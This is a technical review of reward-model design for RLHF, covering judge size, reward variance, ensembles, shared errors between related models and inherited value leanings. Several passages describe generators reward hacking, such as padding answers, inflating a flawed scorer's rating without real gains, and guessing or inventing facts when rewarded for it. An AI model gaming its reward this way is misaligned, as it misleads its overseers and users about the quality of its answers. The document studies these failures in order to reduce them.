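| Judge | Average accuracy on five tests | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.5% | 449 |
| 14B | 66.2% | 378 |
| 32B | 66.5% | 244 |
| 30B (3B) | 66.7% | 284 |
| 235B (22B) | 67.2% | 207 |

Training with any judge of 14B parameters or more brought the generator within a percentage point of the accuracy it reached with the largest judge. Two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, did about as well as the largest Qwen3 judge, leading to accuracies of 67.5% and 66.9%. The judge is given the solution, so it only has to recognize a matching step, which takes much less knowledge than solving the problem.

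The 8B judge is the exception. A simpler reward that considered only the format and the final answer reached 64.5%, so using the 8B judge to assess the steps was worse than not assessing them. A judge seems to need a certain minimum ability before its detailed feedback helps.

Larger judges mostly led to shorter answers too. Xu and colleagues think a medium-sized judge can match steps, but deciding whether an extra step was useful takes a larger one. If the generator will serve many users, shorter answers could matter more than one more point of accuracy, because the company pays for every token the generator writes.

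A much more capable model than the generator wrote the solutions, so part of the judging had been done in advance. They cost about $670 in API fees, a small expense next to the 1,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. But they only exist for problems with a known answer, not for open-ended requests such as writing a poem about autumn. Larger judges have also brought steadier gains elsewhere. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), each increase in judge size from 7B to 72B improved a 7B generator.

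### What would a fair test look like?

In all of these experiments, the runs with smaller reward models used less compute. A fair test would give every run the same total compute for training the reward model, writing and scoring answers, and updating the generator. A run with a small reward model could then use the compute it saves for something else.

Using a smaller reward model can save a lot of compute when the generator is small. With a 7B generator and GRPO without a reference model, as in NVIDIA's main recipe, the generator needs 56 billion operations per token. A 7B reward model adds 14 billion and a 72B one adds 144 billion, for totals of 70 billion and 200 billion if the reward model reads every token. The compute for 800 steps with the 72B reward model would be enough for almost 2,300 steps with the 7B one, or for 800 steps with 23 answers per prompt instead of 8.

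The extra steps may not help. NVIDIA's run of 950 steps with the 7B reward model was no better than its run of 550 steps after accounting for style. Hou's results suggest that extra answers help a little, but less than a larger reward model does. Both are rough evidence from experiments with other aims, and neither tested the more promising option of using the savings for new preference comparisons or a larger generator.

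For a very large generator, comparing reward models at equal training steps would be nearly as fair as comparing them at equal compute. Under GRPO, a 175B generator could train for only about 19% more steps on the same compute with a 6B reward model than with a 175B one.

The test would also need settings tuned separately for each reward model, since the 7B and 72B models in NVIDIA's experiments needed different ones. It would need several runs per size, because many of the differences reported so far are around one point. People or automatic checks should evaluate the final generators, with some control for length, so that a reward model doesn't appear better just because its generator learned to produce answers that a similar judge model scores highly.

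There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that compares reward model sizes under a fixed total compute budget. The closest is *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which fixes the total number of operations and counts the reward model's share. It compares rule-based rewards, which need little compute, with a process reward model, which takes a noticeable part of the budget away from writing answers and updating the generator. It doesn't compare reward models of different sizes. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) also fixes a budget, but only for sampling, and its rewards come from checking whether the answer is right.

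## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse generator?

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure how far apart its scores are, which matters in reinforcement learning, or how well it scores the generator's own answers, which the test set doesn't contain. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still train a generator slowly, or train it to do the wrong thing. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better generators.

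### Scores that are too close together

Suppose a generator writes four answers to a prompt, each equally often, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | True quality | Accurate scorer | Spread-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The accurate scorer ranks all six pairs correctly. The spread-out scorer swaps B and C, so its accuracy is 83%.

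Imagine that the generator has one adjustable number for each answer, and that a higher number makes the answer more probable. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty then changes each number in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

For answer A, this is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 with the accurate scorer and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 with the spread-out one, about 33 times as much. The spread-out scorer wrongly pushes C up and B down, but true quality still rises about 27 times as fast at the start as it does with the accurate scorer.

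*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing factor reward variance. It is the average squared distance between the scores of a particular generator's answers to a prompt and the mean of those scores. In the example, it is 0.000125 for the accurate scorer and 0.139 for the other.

They prove that low reward variance makes learning slow, however accurate the scorer is. The time until the generator improves by a given amount is at least

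constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on things like the size of the improvement, the KL penalty and the maximum answer length. The bound holds for both true quality and the reward model's score. For the simplified generator in the example, the exponent is −1/2, so dividing the variance by 1,111 multiplies the minimum time by 33.

A second theorem compares two extreme scorers. One ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, and the generator can take arbitrarily long to learn. The other scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks almost everything else wrongly, yet the generator learns the good answer quickly. The theorem shows that such scorers exist, but it doesn't show that accurate reward models usually behave this way.

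The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small updates, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The comparison of extreme scorers also assumes that the generator has a separate parameter for every answer, so what it learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones.

Best-of-*n* sampling is not affected because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice there. This may partly explain why Hou and colleagues' better reward models helped more with picking answers than with PPO.

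### Does GRPO solve the problem?

GRPO removes the difference in scale by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. In the example, the accurate scorer's values for A to D become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the spread-out scorer's become +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34. True quality now initially rises 25% faster with the accurate scorer than with the spread-out one.

Small differences between real scores may not reflect quality, though. If a reward model scores four answers between 0.50 and 0.53, the differences may come from a stray comma or a slightly longer sentence. GRPO gives them as much influence as a gap between an excellent answer and a terrible one. Razin and colleagues raise a related objection to scaling up all the scores. When the true gradient is tiny, chance differences between sampled answers can dominate the estimate, and scaling amplifies them too. In their preliminary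 tests, scaling up the rewards did not change the results.

### What happened in experiments

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia generator on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ranked answers, and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold evaluator. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's answers and the generator's own. They also added a deliberately flattened scorer, which ranked answers as the gold evaluator did but gave scores a thousand times smaller for half the prompts.

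| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold evaluator | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened scorer improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. Some of the trained reward models beat the gold evaluator for the first couple of epochs, but with longer training their gains leveled off sooner and could reverse.

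The normalization helps explain the gold evaluator's slow start. Razin and colleagues gave every scorer the same overall spread across all prompts and answers, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of that spread found among answers to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the gold evaluator's spread was between prompts, which doesn't help train the generator because it controls only its answers.

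Across the six scorers other than the gold evaluator, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early gain in true quality. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. But high variance is not enough to make a scorer effective for training. The correlation for variance alone was only 0.41 with a 1B generator, and 0.26 when that generator's supervised fine-tuning used the reward model's training data.

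These runs used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards as GRPO does. That division would cancel most of the thousandfold flattening, so the clearest demonstration of the theory may not apply to GRPO.

### The best scorer depends on the generator

Reward variance depends on which answers a generator tends to write. A reward model might separate a weak generator's answers clearly but give a stronger generator's answers nearly identical scores. Razin and colleagues tested this by training six generators against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true quality:

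| Generator | GRM, 2B | GRM, 3B | Tülu 2, 8B | RM-Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

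The 8B reward model was the most accurate of the four on UltraFeedback's answers, but only one generator performed best when trained with it. Some of the gaps are within the variation between runs, especially in the last row.

RM-Gemma is a scorer with high variance and low accuracy. Its reward variance was the highest for every generator, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. The 3B SFT generator gained 0.870 in RM-Gemma's score but only 0.243 in true quality.

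Size doesn't seem to determine reward variance, since both the lowest and the highest values for the Pythia generators came from 2B reward models. Under GRPO, variance predicted generator improvement poorly. For Pythia 1B, the reward model with the lowest variance trained the best generator, with a gain of 0.131 compared with 0.101 for the 8B reward model. For the Llama 3.2 1B SFT model, all four reward models did about equally well.

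### Answers the reward model has not seen

The scorer trained on UltraFeedback's answers correctly judged 76.2% of pairs from that dataset but only 58.7% of pairs from the generator, even before reinforcement learning had changed the generator.

Even with unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers, training can settle on the wrong generator. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that reward model training finds the weights that best fit the SFT model's answers. Once the generator has changed, other weights would usually fit its answers better.

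Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's weights can reproduce human preferences exactly, so training has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and the errors fall where the training data is thin. A more flexible network should need fewer of these trade-offs, which may be one reason the larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were harder to exploit.

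Collecting new comparisons on the generator's latest answers takes time and money, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those whose answers the generator has become more likely to write:

weight = (new probability of preferred answer / old probability) × (new probability of rejected answer / old probability)

If the preferred answer has become three times as probable and the rejected one twice as probable, the comparison's weight rises from 1 to 6. If one has doubled and the other has halved, the weight stays at 1.

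These weights can easily become very large when answers are long. If each token in two 200-token answers becomes 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01^400, or about 54. A few comparisons can then dominate the training, and the theoretical error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. One standard remedy is to raise the weight to a power below 1. A power of one-half reduces 54 to about 7.

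In principle, the reward model needs retraining after every update to the generator. That would take far too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it in stages, with many generator updates in between. They report that this produced better generators than ordinary PPO, DPO and two related methods on summarization and chatbot tasks. The method needs no new labels, but it adds no new information either, so if the generator starts using a trick that appears in none of the old answers, reweighting those answers won't make the reward model penalize it.

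### Which errors do harm?

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors make no difference to training and others speed it up.

| Error by the reward model | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the generator learns to write the bad answer |
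| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful, because the generator can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the generator's average | Harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the generator almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Helpful, because the generator moves past it |

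The last row is surprising. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true quality of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The generator initially writes the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time, so its average quality is 0. With perfectly correct scores, the first push toward the best answer is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the first push toward the mediocre one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre answer therefore gains eight times as fast, and the generator stalls at that answer.

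If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average score falls to −0.9. The best answer now gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the mediocre one gets 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, so the generator moves directly toward the best answer.

The theory covers a single prompt and a much simpler model than a transformer. If learning to write a mediocre answer also makes the best answer more likely, wrongly penalizing the mediocre one can hold the generator back instead of helping it. Errors on rare answers are harmless only for a limited amount of training. The longer training runs, the rarer an answer has to be for the proof to apply.

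Shang and colleagues found the same kind of stalling with GRPO when they trained a 1.7B generator to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier, the generator sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could fix this, but in the setting they examined most closely, about half of the runs trained this way learned neither constraint.

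#### An accuracy measure that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the rejected answer scores below the generator's average. Suppose that average is 0.5 and the preferred answer scores 0.1. If the rejected answer scores 0.3, the pair counts as an error under plain accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If it scores 0.7, the pair counts as an error under both.

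The comparison of the two measures used four generators, each trained against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination and ArmoRM again as the gold evaluator. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting each pair of answers by how likely the generator was to write them did not consistently improve the prediction. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

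Choosing the reward model with the highest plain accuracy would have lost 26% of the best available gain for the 3B Llama generator and 18% for the 1B one. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have selected the best reward model for both. For a third generator, OLMo 2 1B, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22% of the best available gain, compared with 16% for plain accuracy.

Both measures also failed to predict a case where training made the generator worse. InternLM2, a 1.8B reward model, had a plain accuracy of 82.8% and gave the best results when used to train OLMo. Its harm-aware accuracy for the 1B Llama generator was 85.0%, but training that generator against it lowered true quality by 1.9 points, while every other reward model raised quality by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

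#### A 0.6B scorer that teaches as well as an 8B one

The 13 reward models included four sizes from Skywork's Qwen3 series, which differ by about 17 points on RewardBench 2. Their generators were almost equally good:

| Gain in true quality | 0.6B scorer | 1.7B scorer | 4B scorer | 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
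| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 2.200 | 2.203 | 2.201 | 2.214 |

The 0.6B scorer had a plain accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 83.4% for the 8B scorer. Its harm-aware accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 90.4% depending on the generator, always one to three points below the 8B scorer's. The 8B scorer's higher accuracy on both measures did not reliably produce better generators. In Skywork's Llama series, the 1B scorer trained a better generator than the 8B scorer in all four cases, even though the latter had the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 13 scorers.

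Shang and colleagues' results are some of the strongest evidence for small reward models, but they cover only short training runs with small generators. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model's advantage appeared late in training. Shang and colleagues made two passes over about 10,000 prompts with a small learning rate, so most of their generators may never have reached that stage.

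The choice of gold evaluator also affects which reward model appears best. When ArmoRM was the evaluator, the 3B reward model GRM produced the largest gain in the 1B Llama generator, 0.457, compared with 0.384 for the 0.6B Skywork scorer. When Shang and colleagues used Skywork's 8B Llama model as the evaluator instead, the 0.6B scorer produced a larger gain than GRM, 0.503 compared with 0.466. Those results varied by about 0.1 between runs, and a Skywork evaluator may give higher scores to generators trained with other Skywork models.

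### Several small scorers instead of one large one

If a single reward model makes unpredictable mistakes, a team can train several, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The models usually learn from the same preference comparisons but start with different randomly initialized heads or see the data in a different order. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

Suppose three scorers give one answer 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and another answer 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9. The second answer has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8, but only because one scorer gave it 1.9. If the training program uses the lowest score instead, the first answer ranks higher, with 0.7 against 0.2. A milder option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement between scorers from the average.

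Coste and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first released in 2023, and found that they reduced overoptimization in both best-of-*n* sampling and PPO. Razin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that using several scorers may also reduce the risk that all of them give the generator's answers nearly equal scores.

An ensemble needs more memory and compute, though. Five frozen 7B reward models take up 70 GB, as much as one 35B model. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed et al., 2024) puts several scalar heads on one shared transformer, so a single pass produces all the scores. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, four extra heads add only 16,388 parameters to a 7B model. Ahmed and colleagues report results similar to those of a full ensemble, with far less memory and training time.

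The saving probably has a drawback, because all the heads use the same hidden state. If the shared layers don't represent whether a date is correct, no head can penalize a wrong date, and the heads may agree on a bad score.

Full ensembles have a milder version of this problem. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, averaging *k* members gives an error variance of

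σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging more can never reduce it by more than 50%. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with shared errors either. If every scorer has learned to reward length, even the lowest score goes up when the generator pads its answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2024). Their ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in reward model training. A team that starts every reward model from the same public model doesn't get that extra diversity.

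## Should the reward model start from the generator's weights?

For reinforcement learning, the safest starting point for the reward model seems to be the generator's SFT model or a close relative. The best evidence comes from experiments in which reward models closely related to the generator trained better generators than more accurate but more distantly related ones did. The main argument against a shared starting point is that models with a common origin make some of the same mistakes, so the reward model may fail to penalize the generator's typical errors.

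A team can start the reward model from the pretrained base model, the SFT model, a later chat checkpoint or a model from a different family. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the SFT model as the typical choice, although Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with plain GPT-3.

### Which start gives the most accurate reward model?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using a small preference dataset. Malik and colleagues tried fewer starting points but used about 350,000 comparisons. Both teams tested Tülu 3, an open chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers published the weights after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

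| Starting model | RewardBench 2, large dataset | RewardBench, small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | Not in this comparison |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | Not in this comparison |

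The pretrained Llama model was the worst starting point in both studies. SFT added 11 points with the small dataset and only 3 with the large one, perhaps because a large preference dataset teaches a base model much of what it would have learned in SFT. The two benchmarks also differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. In the small-data study, ordinary chat questions were easy from any starting point, and the improvement came mostly from safety and difficult chat questions.

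Results differ on how the training stages after SFT affect the reward model. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, each later stage lowered the score, and accuracy on reasoning fell from 85.8% to 78.5%. This surprised the team, because Tülu's last stage trains mathematics. In Malik's tests, the average hardly changed between the SFT model and the final version, though factual accuracy rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4. With plenty of preference data, the choice among these checkpoints probably makes little difference.

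The choice of model family can matter more. Ahrabian's team improved the score by 3% to 14% by switching from Llama 3, the most common starting model on RewardBench, to the best model of similar size. Skills also carry over from the starting model to the reward model. Malik's reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, scored up to 71.6 on the mathematics questions, while a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9.

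If accuracy were all that mattered, a team would start the reward model from whichever model was best at the skills being judged, even if the generator came from another family.

### Does the reward model need to know what the generator knows?

Meta had a different reason for starting Llama 2's reward models from its chat model. It wanted them to have the same knowledge as the chat model, arguing that a mismatch could lead a reward model to favor invented facts. Meta reported no experiment comparing this choice with another starting point.

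Suppose a user asks who built the organ in a small village church. One answer names the right person and another names someone who never existed. There are four possible cases:

| | Reward model has the fact | Reward model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Generator has the fact | The true answer scores higher | The true and invented names may score the same |
| Generator lacks the fact | A lucky guess scores well and a wrong one scores badly | An invented name can go unnoticed |

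Training can go wrong when only one of the two models has learned the fact. If that model is the generator, training doesn't favor the true name. If it is the reward model, the generator may learn that confidently naming someone is sometimes rewarded, and do the same for churches it has learned nothing about.

#### When the reward model knows less

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested what a reward model does when it lacks a fact. They trained Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the training data and all wrong in the other.

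As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 1 and the second's toward 0. So when a reward model lacks the fact it needs to check an answer, it gives the usual score of the training examples it also couldn't check, rather than a random score. If labelers mostly preferred answers full of obscure detail, the model may reward such detail whether or not it is true.

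#### When the reward model knows more

Kang and colleagues also trained generators with PPO, using a reward based on the known right answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. If the generator has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

A random guess among four options scores −1.75 points on average. When declining to answer scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was the better choice, and the generator increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, answering was worthwhile only if *p*, the probability of being correct, was above 60%, and the generator increasingly declined.

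A better-informed reward model doesn't necessarily encourage the generator to make up answers, but it will if it scores "I don't know" as badly as a wrong answer. Preference data could easily teach it to do that, because raters comparing two answers rarely find "I don't know" the more helpful one.

#### What matching can and can't fix

Starting both models from the same weights gives them roughly the same knowledge, but this doesn't help when both lack the relevant fact. The reward model then can't detect that the organ builder is invented. Kang's team found that overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones, so they trained "conservative" reward models that avoid high scores for unfamiliar claims. Using these reward models produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than using standard ones.

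This strengthens Meta's argument. If the two models share the same knowledge, the claims unfamiliar to the reward model are mostly the generator's guesses, so a conservative score mostly penalizes guesses, which are the claims it should penalize. A less knowledgeable reward model would also penalize true claims that the generator had good reason to make. This is only an inference, because Kang's team didn't compare reward models with different starting weights.

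Meta's training also partly contradicted its argument. Its smaller generators were trained on answers written by the 70B model, and those answers probably included facts that a 7B model had never learned.

### What happened when researchers trained generators

Malik's team used PPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B against 17 reward models. Before PPO, this generator averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models, all trained for one pass at the same learning rate.

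| Preference data | Reward model's start | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tülu | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu and Skywork | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu and Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu and Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
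| Skywork | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

(The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they can't be compared with the PPO scores.)

On the same data, the reward models that started from Llama Instruct were more accurate and better at picking answers than those that started from the generator's own weights. But in PPO they improved the generator by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.3 for the others. The Llama-based reward model that scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2 improved the generator no more than a Tülu-based one that scored 42.0.

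The exact checkpoint mattered much less. Two reward models that started from the final version of Tülu 3 led to PPO scores of 59.8 and 59.9, about the same as reward models that started from the SFT model. Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those in PPO, led to lower scores of 57.0 and 58.5.

Malik and colleagues concluded that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the generator, but they tested only one pretrained family. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in post-training. The team used only reward models with the generator's tokenizer because others are complicated to use in PPO.

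The experiment is therefore a weak test of Meta's argument. The two starting models should have nearly the same factual knowledge, since they share all their pretraining. When trained on the Tülu data, the best Llama-based reward model even scored slightly higher on judging facts than the best Tülu-based one, 75.4 against 74.3.

#### Why might a distant start do harm?

Low reward variance could explain the gap, because scores that are too close together slow PPO without affecting best-of-*n*. Malik's team repeated the Llama-based runs with the KL penalty's weight reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. Relative to the penalty, this is like multiplying every score by about 1.5, which would not have been enough if the scores needed to be spread further apart than that.

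In a separate test on 977 prompts with answers from eight models, reward models ranked the answers of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the team grouped the reward models by training data. A Llama-based reward model could therefore pull the generator toward Llama's style without making its answers more correct.

Other experiments show that a reward model doesn't always need to start from weights close to the generator's. NVIDIA successfully trained Qwen3 generators with a reward model from the older Qwen2.5 series, and Shang and colleagues improved Llama and OLMo generators with reward models built on Qwen3. Neither team isolated the effect of the starting weights, and NVIDIA used GRPO, which would remove a difference in reward scale.

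### Do models from one base share blind spots?

In their work on ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much pretraining shapes a reward model's errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models on the same corpus, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 at each size. These 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

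Next, one reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers and the others scored its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave the chosen answers significantly higher scores than reward models from other runs did. The gap remained in the larger models. Two reward models from different runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Changing only the random seed in pretraining was enough to change which bad answers a reward model chose.

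Reward models share these errors with one another, and ordinary language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

The team's regression estimates this rate at roughly 54% for two models of average accuracy that share a developer and an architecture, and 40% for two that share neither. So choosing another family would remove some of the shared errors but leave most of them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across families.

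Very closely related models can give the same wrong answer almost every time they are both wrong. On a second set of questions, a 90B Llama model for images and text gave the same wrong answer as the text-only Llama 70B on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge others. Each judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own, so it also accepted wrong answers that the two models shared. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some gave especially inflated scores to models from their own developer. A reward model that relies on its own factual knowledge could likewise accept wrong answers from a generator that shares its errors.

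*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure is probably misleading, though, because every error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose half of the questions resolve as "yes" and two models give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is 0.0625, so the correlation of the errors is

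0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

The rate of identical wrong answers is better evidence, because it doesn't have this built-in overlap.

### Do reward models inherit values?

When a question has no right answer, the starting model's leanings can affect the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

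Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about relationships and none about achievement. The Llama group averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

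The language models' own word probabilities showed the same difference, even before chat training. To see whether preference data would remove it, the team trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed about the same. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two groups.

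Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original weights frozen, so full training might have removed more of the difference. They also looked mainly at one-word answers and did not train generators against their reward models.

If a Llama-based reward model trains a Llama generator, it may favor a leaning the generator already has, and the KL penalty also holds the generator near its starting point. A Gemma-based reward model would push the other way, but that would only replace one company's accidental leaning with another's. Training on more preference data seems better, because it brings the reward model's scores closer to what people chose.

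### Which risk matters more?

Malik's team measured how much a poor match hurts training, while the studies of shared errors and values measured this only indirectly. None of them varied whether the reward model and the generator shared a base and then checked which mistakes remained in the generator. A shared base is therefore the better default for the reward model used in training, at least with PPO. Malik's team recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished reward model.

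The risk of shared blind spots is a good reason not to evaluate the trained generator with the same reward model or a close relative. A team can instead use people, automatic checks and a model from another family. That model can be useful for evaluation even if it would work poorly for training, since Malik's Llama-based reward models were very good at picking answers.

### What does a smaller model from the same family keep?

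A smaller reward model from the generator's family usually has the same tokenizer and similar pretraining data. If the developer fine-tuned both models the same way, they also share much of the lineage that mattered in Malik's runs. Those runs all used 8B models for both roles, so they don't show whether a smaller model from the same family is close enough to the generator.

A smaller model from the same family probably has similar value leanings too. Christian's team compared Llama models from 1B to 70B with Gemma models from 2B to 27B. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned toward "freedom" and the Gemma model toward "love". The difference generally grew with size, so a small reward model may have the same leaning as its family in a weaker form.

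A smaller scorer mostly loses knowledge and skill. Among Malik's Llama-based reward models, the 8B model built from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint scored 7.5 points lower than the 70B one on factual accuracy and 9.9 points lower on mathematics.

Kim's team also reports that models of different sizes make less similar errors. A small reward model might therefore catch a few mistakes that a full copy of the generator would miss, but it would make more of its own. If the generator were large, the small reward model would often lack knowledge that the generator has, as in the organ builder example. Training the reward model conservatively would discourage the generator from inventing names, but would also teach it to leave out true ones.

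## Can one network both generate and score?

One network can both generate and score answers. The safest designs freeze the weights that the two tasks share, so that training the generator can't change how the scorer processes an answer. Some developers instead have the generator score its own answers while all its weights are still changing. This needs no second network, but there is little published evidence on how it compares with a separate scorer.

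| Design | What scoring adds to the generator | Can a given answer's score change as the generator trains? |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads on one body | An output layer | Yes |
| Frozen body with adapters | An output layer and perhaps a small set of weights | No |
| Probe on hidden states | A small layer | Only if it reads the generator being trained |
| Implicit reward | Nothing, if there is already a reference model | Yes |
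| Generator prompted as a judge | Nothing | Yes |

### Two heads on one body

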